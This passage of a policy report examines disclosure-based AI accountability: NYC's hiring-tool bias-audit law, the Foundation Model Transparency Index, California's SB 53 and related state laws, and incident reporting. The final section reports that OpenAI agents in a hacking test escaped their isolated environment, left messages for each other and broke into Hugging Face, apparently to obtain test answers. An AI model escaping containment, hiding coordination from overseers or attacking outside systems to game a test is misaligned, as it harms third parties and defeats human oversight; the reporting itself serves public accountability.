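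Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, blame industry lobbying for the narrow definition, which they conclude led most companies to consider their tools exempt. They interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023, mainly to learn how auditors experienced the law, and read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. The interviews are good evidence of how people in the business understood the definition, but weaker evidence of why the department chose it. Civil-society groups, including some of the researchers, sent 13 of the comments and software developers sent seven. In response to the comments, the department widened the technical part of the definition but kept the test of how much weight the employer gives the output, the part employers can most easily arrange to suit themselves.

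### Null compliance

About five months after the law took effect, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

An outsider can't tell how many of the employers with no audit on their websites, about 95% of the total, were breaking the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the report where nobody would find it. It may also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private.

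Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The term describes the limits of what the public knows, since each covered employer has still either obeyed the law or broken it. The compliance rate in the sample could be anywhere from under 5%, if the law covered all 391 employers, to 100%, if it covered only the 18 that posted audits. Nobody can narrow that range without the power to demand internal records.

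*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer search that ran into the same problem. The team, which included two people who work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for published audits. They found them for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap between the two figures doesn't measure evasion, because not all tracking software scores people and some of these companies may not use it for jobs in New York.

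Coverage is therefore the law's worst failure. Some laws set a threshold that lets everyone see who is exempt, but under this one each employer decides privately whether it is covered. The city could fix much of this by requiring every employer that uses scoring software to state publicly whether the law applies to it and, if not, why. Inspectors could check whether those statements are true, but they can do very little when an employer says nothing.

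### How the audit is calculated

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who move forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method harms the group. The rule is not the legal test of discrimination, because an employer may be able to justify a method with a lower ratio and can still lose in court over one with a higher ratio.

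Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 42 of the women advance. The women's impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 0.84, and the employer appears to have little to worry about. Suppose the tool also rejected 20 people whose sex nobody recorded. The auditor has to report their number but leaves them out of the calculation, even though the true ratio depends on how many of them were women.

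| The 20 unrecorded applicants | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the audit | 50 of 100 (50%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 0.84 (women) |
| All women | 50 of 100 (50%) | 42 of 120 (35%) | 0.70 (women) |
| 13 women and 7 men | 50 of 107 (46.7%) | 42 of 113 (37.2%) | 0.795 (women) |
| All men | 50 of 120 (41.7%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 0.99 (men) |

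If the 20 were all men, neither sex's ratio would fall below 0.8. If at least 13 were women, the women's ratio would. If half were men and half were women, the ratio would stay at 0.84, so missing data don't necessarily distort an audit. They distort it when the people who leave the question blank differ from those who answer it, and readers can't tell from the published figures whether they differ.

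Some tools score applicants without selecting any. For these, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants, and compares the rates in the same way. This can hide a large difference among the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the scoring rates are equal and the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, then 16% of the men and 4% of the women get an interview. The impact ratio for interviews is 0.25, but the law does not require anyone to calculate it.

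### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They entered the results in a single dataset and checked each entry against the original report.

About 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex. A single low ratio can easily come from chance, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, some for groups of a dozen people. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues gathered were above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that the share is this high because employers have freedom to decide what falls within the law. If so, the published figures make the typical tool look better than it is.

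The bigger problem was information that the audits lacked. In 83% of them, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several the people with missing data far outnumbered the rest. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits for each group's selection rate. If *n* applicants are known to belong to a group, *s* of them advanced, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, then

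*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

The lower limit assumes that all the unrecorded applicants belonged to the group and failed, and the upper limit assumes that they all belonged to it and advanced. For the women in the example, the limits are 35% and 51.7%. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the women's impact ratio could range from 0.70 to 1.03.

On this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues admit that the missing applicants probably do not all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Both figures measure how often an audit with a good result could not rule out a bad one, not how many tools discriminate.

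The rules let an auditor use "test data" instead of data from real applicants when there is too little real data for a statistically meaningful result, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case the scores came from a random-number generator, and in another the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group, so these audits didn't measure how the tools treat people.

Even real data may come from other companies. An employer can rely on figures pooled from several users of the same tool if it contributes its own data or has never used the tool before. Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted about tools from HireVue, a maker of hiring software, appeared to share results from the same underlying analyses. Pooling would be a lawful explanation, but Gerchick and colleagues could not establish the cause. Pooled figures don't show how applicants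 fare at a particular company, and results may differ between companies because employers often set different cut-off scores for the same tool.

Employers and auditors sometimes erased an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The law requires a new audit every year for as long as the employer uses the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

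The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor usually holds the model and its training data, and New York City has little power over vendors based elsewhere. The department's guidance states that the vendor is not responsible for the audit. The law therefore does not hold the company that knows most about the tool accountable, which is one reason the discrimination lawsuit against Workday, another maker of hiring software, has attracted so much interest.

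### An audit that nobody can fail

Local Law 144 doesn't require a tool to treat groups equally. An employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.3 may keep using the tool as long as it publishes the figure. To show employers how to comply, the department's rules include a sample audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In the sample, three of the 12 Asian women (25%) scored above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, which gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33.

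The law relies on publicity to make hiring fairer. Job seekers are meant to read the audits and avoid the worst employers, and employers are meant to demand fairer tools to protect their reputations. That is a lot to expect of someone who needs a job, who would have to find the audit, understand a table of ratios and be in a position to apply elsewhere. An employer may also look worse than its rivals simply because it was the only one to publish an audit.

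Employers that publish their audits take on a legal risk that those who publish nothing avoid. Federal law separately forbids selection methods that harm a protected group without good reason, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help a rejected applicant's lawyer argue such a case. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body has promised to protect employers who publish such figures under a local law. They put the maximum penalty for a year without an audit at $547,500 and note that a discrimination case can cost much more.

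In the deterrence formula, *F* is at most $547,500 a year, and *G* includes both the cost of the audit and the cost of any lawsuits the employer may avoid by staying silent. If the city caught one offender in a hundred, the expected fine would be at most $5,475 a year. For a large employer with a bad ratio, breaking the law would be much cheaper than complying.

*F* could be larger than that. The law treats a failure to notify a candidate as a separate violation, and one of the auditors in Groves and colleagues' study said it was unclear whether fines apply to each candidate. If they do, an employer that failed to notify 10,000 applicants could owe up to $15 million. The city could test that interpretation without a new law.

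Since January 2026, it has been a civil-rights violation in Illinois to use AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). But Illinois does not require a bias audit, so an employer there may never calculate the ratio that would reveal the violation. New York City requires employers to calculate it but imposes no consequence for the result. A law that required the audit and banned discriminatory effects would be stronger than either.

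The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. New York's audits could continue because the city's rules set out their own formula, but readers would lose the only widely used benchmark for the results.

### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

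In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's auditors called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department mostly waited for complaints, and very few arrived. To find out why, the auditors phoned the city's 311 hotline and posed as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They write for DCI Consulting, which carries out audits under the law and so has an interest in how strictly the city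 enforces it.)

A better hotline would have a limited effect. Applicants usually learn from the employer that it used a scoring tool, so the law works best against employers that have partly complied, and one that posts neither an audit nor a notice will rarely face a complaint.

The department reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the data and methods, the independence of the auditors and how companies had posted the results. The department had a formal enforcement workbook and could call on the city's technology office for expert help, but made little use of either.

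The 17 are potential violations, and a full investigation might clear some of the companies. But all 32 companies in the sample had made some effort to comply, because their names came from Cornell University and ACLU publications that listed companies with audits on their websites. Checking them could not reveal employers that should have published an audit and hadn't.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office and monitor whether companies renew their audits each year. It would not study why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had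 listed. An agency that investigates only complaints, and receives hardly any, would see no evidence of widespread non-compliance even if most employers were breaking the law.

The department seems to have lacked staff and interest more than legal power. The Comptroller's auditors concluded that it could investigate on its own initiative, although Wright and colleagues thought the law gave it no authority to do so.

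Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the department's commissioner in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) described an AI strategy that emphasizes enforcing existing laws. The following month, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advised companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools, advice that seems sound given Levine's record.

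The law looks much as it did in 2023. Cunningham and Witt, writing in August 2026, describe the same duties and daily penalties, and mention no case in which the department has fined an employer. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. Extra inspectors could catch companies that publish poor audits, and perhaps some that wrongly claim to be exempt. They can do nothing about the bank in the earlier example, which is acting legally because it gives the score no more weight than its recruiter's judgment.

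### What the law achieved

The best defence of Local Law 144 is that it forced employers to measure bias in their hiring software, which outsiders had almost no way to do. Before July 2023, a rejected applicant who suspected a commercial hiring tool of bias had no right to see any figures. By the end of 2024 there were 116 audits, and more than half contained at least one figure that the employer would presumably have preferred not to publish.

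Much of the criticism of the law relies on information that the law made public. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate the effect of missing data because the rules make auditors report how many applicants they left out. The Comptroller's auditors could find 17 potential violations because the companies had to publish their audits. Some employers may have dropped a tool after seeing a draft audit, and nobody outside would know. Human recruiters don't publish their impact ratios, so nobody can rule out that some of these tools are fairer than the people they assist.

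This is an achievement, but it has benefited researchers and regulators more than applicants. The figures come from employers that chose to publish them. Wright and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

Published audits can also mislead. When the law took effect, some news outlets described it as requiring companies to prove their software was free of bias. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit left out how many applicants were in each group. Another auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

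Several of the repairs that Gerchick and colleagues propose would cost little. Employers would send every audit to the department, which would keep all of them, including old ones, on one public website in a standard format so that they are easier to find and compare. The city would still have to rewrite the definition to cover employers that consider themselves exempt, and set a minimum standard to give a bad ratio any consequence.

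Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that borrows from New York City's and takes effect in October 2027. According to Cunningham and Witt, it keeps the notices to applicants but leaves out the bias audits.

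## Public reporting by AI developers

State laws on frontier AI rely on public disclosure, as New York City's hiring law does. They mostly require the kinds of safety documents that leading developers were already publishing voluntarily. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign proposals by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

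### Voluntary, required and financial documents

A model card describes a single AI model's intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. A safety framework describes the company's procedures, such as which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Developers began publishing both voluntarily, so they could choose what to include and stop at any time.

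State laws now require large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. The laws specify the topics, and the state can fine a company that leaves one out or misleads its readers. California lets a developer put the required facts in its usual model card, so the same document can contain both required and voluntary disclosures.

Securities filings are a much older form of public reporting. A company that sells shares to the American public must describe its finances and main risks, an outside auditor must check its annual accounts, and investors can sue if the company misleads them. These filings are meant to inform investors, who are not necessarily the people the company's models might harm.

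### How publication could change a company

The argument for disclosure is that a company takes more care when outsiders can see what it does. It works in four steps:

1. The developer publishes the facts that matter, including some it would rather keep to itself.
2. The facts are true, and uniform enough for a reader to compare one company with another.
3. Somebody with influence over the company uses them, such as a customer, an investor, a journalist or a prosecutor.
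4. The company then changes what it does, and not just what it writes.

If any step fails, the company can carry on as before. New York City's hiring law mostly failed at the first step.

Governments can require disclosure without knowing in advance what a safe model looks like, which is a big advantage over detailed safety rules. John Bailey makes this case in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

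Publication can also be useful even if it doesn't change how any company behaves. Legislators who want to write a better law in three years need evidence about what goes wrong, and published facts serve that purpose as long as they are true and comparable.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other American universities have scored the companies that build these models on how much they disclose.

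*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scores companies on 100 criteria, with one point for each criterion that a company's disclosures satisfy. Of the criteria, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern what happens after release. For example, a company gets one point for disclosing its five largest sources of licensed training data and another for disclosing how much energy the final training run used.

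The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of those submitted reports on themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered the information with some help from an AI agent and checked all of the agent's findings by hand.

The points reward only disclosure. A developer would get the point for publishing a frank account of a poor safety test, but not for running an excellent test and keeping it private. Disclosing how much water a training run used also earns as much as disclosing the results of the risk tests. A high score therefore means that outsiders have more information to judge a company by, not that the company is careful.

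The 13 companies averaged about 40 points out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and the image generator Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a very good one.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They published many test results, but often without the detail outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved the problems or had already seen the answers.

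The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the drop exaggerates how much more secretive companies became. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the criteria and made several stricter, so a company that disclosed the same facts in both years could lose points. The group of companies also changed. Four newcomers scored 14, 14, 26 and 32. Without them the 2025 average would be about 49, so their arrival accounts for roughly half of the drop.

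Some of the remaining decline seems to reflect companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but left them out in 2025. Meta lost 29 points and the French developer Mistral lost 37, while Amazon, which faced the same new criteria, lost only two. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

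Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (December 2025) is still the latest edition. It scored models including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and both companies have since released several newer ones.

IBM's score is good evidence that a company can answer nearly all of these questions and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI could do so with no more harm to its business than IBM, because IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model and its methods are probably worth less to rivals. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, which may well ask for documentation before signing a contract, unlike people using a free chatbot.

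The Index itself has had some influence. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 criteria, mostly because the researchers asked for it. The companies changed what they wrote rather than how they built their models, and by 2025 the average score had fallen almost back to its 2023 level of 37.

### What SB 53 requires developers to publish

California now requires part of this reporting by law. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group wrote in response, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. State senator Scott Wiener then expanded SB 53 into a transparency law, which took effect in January 2026.

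The law's duties depend on two thresholds, set out in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

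Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten topics, including these:

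- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model is dangerous
- the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one
- its use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased models
- the risks from using its models inside the company

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. Developers therefore do not have to publish anything under the law about biased answers, for example.

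Suppose a company has trained a model with three times the threshold amount of computing power but earns only $400 million a year. It must publish the model's release date and intended uses, but it does not have to say whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent. The fines apply only to large frontier developers, so this company could not be fined even for leaving out the release date.

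Outsiders also can't easily check which models are above the computing threshold, since training compute is among the things companies disclose least. From 2027 the law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that they are met. The department can only make recommendations to the legislature, because the final bill dropped a plan to let the attorney general rewrite the definitions.

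A developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the full version for five years. Nobody has to approve a redaction before publication. Summaries of the risks from internal use of models go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

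A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, misleading readers about catastrophic risk or breaking its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the fine. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time is not a violation, even if it turns out to be wrong.

In the deterrence formula, *F* is therefore $1 million for a single violation, so even if detection were certain (*p* = 1), the fine would deter only a company that stood to gain less than $1 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, which means it took in the amount of the maximum fine about every eight minutes. The fine could still matter if it came with a public finding that a company had lied about safety.

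### The law's first year

In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that had reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's own framework. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that at that level the framework required special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI seemed to have released the model without them.

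OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only if a model can also work independently over long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the point in the report it published with the model.

In this case, publication allowed a small group with no special access to compare two documents, find an apparent contradiction and get a public answer from one of the largest AI companies. But the company was interpreting its own unclear sentence, and it released the clarification together with the model to which it applied. Only a court could settle the meaning, and only the attorney general could take the matter to court. No fine under SB 53 is publicly known.

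In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, but SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules did not apply, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway. In August, it asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stronger rules might also help OpenAI by creating an obstacle for its competitors.

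The fullest study of SB 53's first year is *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. In their view, AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench the wrong policy, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because it has companies produce evidence in the meantime and the state check their claims.

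They call the law a "critical first step", but say California still has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover and how detailed a framework must be. Until the state settles how much detail to require, readers will struggle to compare one company's framework with another's. They also want the state to strengthen the system of outside testing, which is the "verify" half of the slogan and so far the weaker one.

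The careers of the report's contributors also suggest that few experts are independent of the companies. Since finishing their work on the report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives the companies' reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

### New York and Illinois

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to bring it close to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026.

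| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Who must publish a framework | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, except universities doing research | The same as California |
| Independent audit of the framework | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
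| Who can seek the fine | The attorney general | The attorney general | The attorney general |

The New York law applies only to models that a company develops or operates at least partly in the state. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, this limit may help the law survive a claim that it interferes with interstate commerce. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that all three laws cover fewer models than the European Union's AI Act, whose computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of theirs.

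The audit is the important difference. The law firm Akerman says California and New York have no clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework, and likens disclosure without verification to "buyer beware". *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement originally, but that it was dropped in later negotiations under heavy industry influence.

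In Illinois, the auditor will check whether the company followed its own framework. The audit should catch a developer that skips a test it promised to run, which neither of the other laws is set up to do, but it won't help if the developer never promised the test.

From January 2027, Illinois will also generally bar large frontier developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, describes penalties of up to $1,000 a day for failing to file or correct a statement. That amount is trivial for these companies, but the filings will give the state a list of the developers that consider themselves covered, which addresses a problem New York City never solved.

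### Promises that a company can rewrite

Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. A company that must follow its published framework still writes that framework and can change it, so the duty may bind the company less than it seems to.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was one of the best-known voluntary frameworks. In the first version, published in September 2023, the company committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. It dropped that commitment in the third version, published in February 2026.

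Anthropic gave several reasons. If it stopped alone, less careful competitors would carry on and set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Its tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act. Governments had done less than it had hoped. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the best-resourced state hackers, were probably beyond any single company.

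Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. Readers may therefore learn more about these risks than before.

The competitive argument is serious, because a pause by one developer might achieve very little if three others continued. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and its promise was valuable because it would bind the company when stopping became expensive. A promise that the company can withdraw at that point gives outsiders little protection.

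In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If several companies adopt this rule, one careless developer could lead all of them to lower their standards.

Revisions can also make a policy stricter. The Next Web reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules because its agents escaped their limits for months before the Hugging Face hack. A law that froze every framework would also prevent such improvements.

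SB 53 allows both kinds of change. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. It doesn't need permission, and the law sets no standard for what counts as a good reason. A company that finds a promise too burdensome can therefore avoid a fine by amending the promise instead of breaking it.

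Anthropic's change did not depend on that clause, because in December 2025 the company had published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the duties in SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The arrangement is lawful and makes some sense, since a company may experiment more freely in a document that carries no penalties. It also means that the most ambitious promises can stay in the voluntary document, where SB 53 does not enforce them.

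### When publicity worked

Publicity has changed AI companies before. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from African and European countries. All three systems did worst on women with darker skin, and the researchers named the companies.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a few months later and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which the earlier study had not named. The table gives the error rates for women with darker skin.

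| Company | First test | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their improvement, and the poor results of Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, suggest that being named prompted the companies to improve. The comparison is not conclusive, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time and they may have been improving too. The named companies also knew which test they had failed, so some of their gain may have come from preparing for it.

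This was a very favourable case for publicity. The result was a single number that any newspaper could print, and because outsiders had measured it, the companies could not choose what to reveal. The remedy also cost the companies little, since a more accurate product is easier to sell. Giving up a profitable model or delaying a release is much more to ask of a company.

Frontier developers' safety reports are harder to use in this way. Each company runs its own tests and describes them in its own terms, and Wan and colleagues found that few outsiders could repeat the tests. A law requiring every developer to run a few of the same tests and publish the scores would come closer to the conditions of 2018. Developers might then train their models to pass those tests, so somebody would have to keep changing the tests.

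### What Anthropic had to tell investors

Anthropic disclosed far more about its finances in 2026 because it wanted to sell shares to the public. A securities filing of 2 November showed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, Fortune reported that month. It also showed a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Anthropic had no duty to publish such figures while it was private, and developers that stay private still have none.

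The law governing these filings is much harsher than SB 53. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a materially false statement in its registration documents, even if the company made the statement in good faith. Anthropic's investors paid about $81 billion for their shares. If a false statement were discovered and the shares fell 10% below the offer price, the claims could reach about $8 billion, or 8,000 times the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53.

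Investors also have a strong financial reason to read the documents, and lawyers have one to sue on their behalf. Nobody has a comparable financial reason to check a safety framework, and the Midas Project, for example, would have earned no money by being right about OpenAI.

The filing is useful even to people who own no shares, because it helps them judge the company's promises to hold back dangerous models. The $895 billion in commitments equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, although the commitments run for many years and revenue has been growing fast. To meet them, the company needs to keep selling better models, which could give it a reason to release a dangerous one.

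Securities law would be a poor substitute for a law on AI safety. It requires a company to disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor, and a danger to the public meets that standard only if it could cost the company money. Filings also tend to describe risks in broad terms, which protects the company from lawsuits, but readers learn little about any particular model. Anthropic had to tell investors how much it had agreed to spend on computing in total, but not how much computing went into each model, which determines whether SB 53 applies.

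## Incident reports and whistleblowers

A developer's published documents mostly describe its plans and the tests it chose to run, and rarely report when a test went wrong. The company has little reason to announce such an event, which may alarm customers and invite lawsuits. If nobody outside noticed it, the company loses nothing by staying silent. Authorities that want to know must either require the company to report the event or hear about it from an employee.

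Companies file incident reports about events, such as a model escaping from its test environment, while whistleblowers are workers who report conduct, such as a manager knowing about the escape and keeping the tests running. Each makes the other more likely to work, because a company has more reason to file an awkward report if an employee might reveal the event anyway, and an employee risks less by speaking up if the law clearly required the company to report it.

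### What California requires

SB 53 obliges every frontier developer to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES). LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis of the act, sets out the four kinds of event that count:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
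- A catastrophic risk, in the law's narrow sense, turns into actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report can be very brief. The statute, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents, but OES has to review only the reports from developers.

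Very little of this becomes public, because the reports are exempt from California's public-records law. OES or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

Keeping incident reports confidential makes sense because a company will probably describe a security failure more frankly if hackers and competitors can't read about it. But confidentiality also leaves the response almost entirely to one office, OES, and LawAI points out that OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior.

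### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and put them in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Without being told to, agents running on two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model, escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

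OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), in late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security investigation after the agents' activity knocked out one of its internal services. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the messages or understand their significance. The company resumed the tests, and within days the agents had reached Hugging Face.

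| Who | When they learned | How |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | By 16 July, when it announced the break-in | Its own security team detected and stopped it |
| OpenAI's security team | 19 July, with the link to Hugging Face made on 20 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| The public | 16 July for the break-in, 21 July for OpenAI's part in it | Statements by the two companies |
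| European Commission | Before OpenAI's public statement, according to a Commission official | OpenAI told it privately |
| Law enforcement | By late July | OpenAI said it had been in contact |
| OES | 21 July at the latest | From the public statement, unless OpenAI told it earlier |
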